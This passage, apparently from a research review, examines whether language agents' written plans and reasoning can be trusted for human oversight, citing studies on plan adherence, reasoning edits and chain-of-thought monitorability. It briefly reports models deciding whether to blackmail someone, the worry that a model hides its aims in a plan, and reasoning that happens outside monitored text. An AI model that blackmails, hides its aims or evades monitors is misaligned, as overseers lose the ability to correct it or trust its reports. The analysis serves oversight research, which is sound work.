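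The actor does not automatically share the planner's common sense. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect language agents to struggle with tasks that need practical know-how, and suggest adding modules that learn narrow skills by reinforcement. The resulting system has a planner and a reward-trained actor, so the designer again has to write a reward for clearing the shelf.

Overseeing an agent through its stated plan also requires that the plan govern the agent's actions, that the planner, actor and human reader interpret the plan's words the same way, and that little of the relevant reasoning happen outside the plan.

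### Whether the stated plan governs the actions

Written reasoning influences what a model does. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that moves through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. When they replaced its reasoning with text from a different decision, its move followed the transplanted text.

Correcting part of the text is less reliable. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to fill in a checklist or similar structure, then give the decision it implied under a fixed rule. On a fact-checking task, the models' decisions matched their own checklists 72% of the time on average, but matched both before and after the checklist was edited only 49% of the time. The models generally followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected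 one, which is a problem for human oversight because it relies on corrections. However, the corrected cases may have been harder, since the model had already got them wrong.

An edit to a model's reasoning can leave later conclusions in place. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) changed a file's status from locked to unlocked in a model's finished reasoning, but a later line was still an instruction not to touch the file, and the model left it alone. Someone who corrects a fact in a plan may therefore have to correct everything that depends on it.

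Such tests can also underestimate the influence of reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined models deciding whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten edits to their reasoning had little effect on the decision, but replacements the models generated themselves sometimes eliminated the behaviour. Models may correct course after unnatural text, so an edit that has no effect doesn't prove the original sentence was irrelevant.

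Agents drift from their plans over a whole task. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* found that a general-purpose executor on household tasks kept the declared structure in 37–50% of runs with plans of four or five steps, but in only 5–21% with six or seven. Liu and colleagues found that repeating the plan every five steps improved success for all four of their models. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) looks for the plan's influence in a model's internal state by replaying the same actions with and without the plan in its history. The two histories also differ in length, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the plan's content.

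Software can enforce a plan instead of leaving the model to follow it. Somov and colleagues had an external tool compute the decision from the checklist, which removed most of the inconsistency. Wu and colleagues had their robot model propose several series of movements, simulated each one, and ran the one whose outcome best matched the written plan. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks, but the method requires a simulator.

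Enforcing a plan may not improve results much by itself. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, DeepSeek-V4 completed 48% of household tasks with the general-purpose executor, 56% when software enforced a fixed plan, and 84% with an enforced hierarchy of subgoals. The kind of plan therefore mattered more than enforcement. A language model also rated the plans, but its ratings barely predicted which tasks would succeed, with correlations of at most 0.18, so reading a plan may show what an agent intends without showing whether the plan will work.

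### Shared words and unwritten reasoning

The soup example shows how hard it is to check that the planner and actor interpret a subgoal in the same way. The robot may have misinterpreted "soup", or interpreted it correctly but reached for the wrong object, and the plan looks the same in both cases. Joint training can also change what a subgoal means. For example, a planner may learn to command a move of 1.25 metres because its actor always stops short of the commanded distance.

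Two human readers who judged 100 runs for *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* also agreed only modestly on whether each run had followed its plan, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The wording of a plan can hide physical dangers, so Feng and colleagues recommend also checking proposed actions against physical limits.

Much of a decision can form before it appears in the model's text. Okcu and colleagues interrupted their model at many points and made it choose a move. The chosen move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text contained an explicit decision, the choice had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 *tokens* (word fragments). The earlier text may still have shaped the choice, but a monitor that relies on the explicit decision detects the choice late.

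Recent models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Wang and colleagues (November 2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that a language model might hide its own aims in a plan. They reply that the model doesn't know its outputs drive an agent, so it has no reason to mislead, and that any long-term scheme would have to be stored in the agent's readable memory. The first reply no longer fits many systems. GPT Astra, for instance, calls a robot's skills directly in *HomeBody*, and HiPER trains its model on the results of its own actions. The second reply is still somewhat persuasive when a model keeps nothing between calls, but it does not cover aims that training has put into the model's weights.

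They also discuss evidence that biased prompts can lead models to invent reasons for an answer without mentioning the bias. They expect that agents won't receive such prompts, and they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. But an agent that reads web pages and emails could still encounter biased wording, because it has no control over how other people write them.

An action can match a plan that did not produce it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that, under their definition, a model whose reasoning drives its actions will be consistent at every step, but a consistent model may still have chosen its actions in some other way. They also compared a driving model before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes, and found that its predicted paths often improved even when its explanations did not.

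A better test is to change the stated reason and see whether the action changes too. If a car changes lanes because of a fallen tree, it should stay in its lane when the tree is gone. Foutter and colleagues trained a driving model to keep its observations, reasoning and actions consistent, and it responded to such altered scenes 1.6 times as well as a leading model.

An actor that must follow its plan strictly is easier to oversee, but it also carries out the planner's mistakes. When Liu and colleagues told agents to patch the code before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small often reproduced the bug first anyway. They interpret this as the agent preferring a more effective order, but it could equally be habit, since the same model mostly followed the standard order when it had no plan. An actor that departs from its plan should therefore explain why. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework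 for grading agents, reserves its lowest plan-adherence score for agents that abandon planned steps without explanation.
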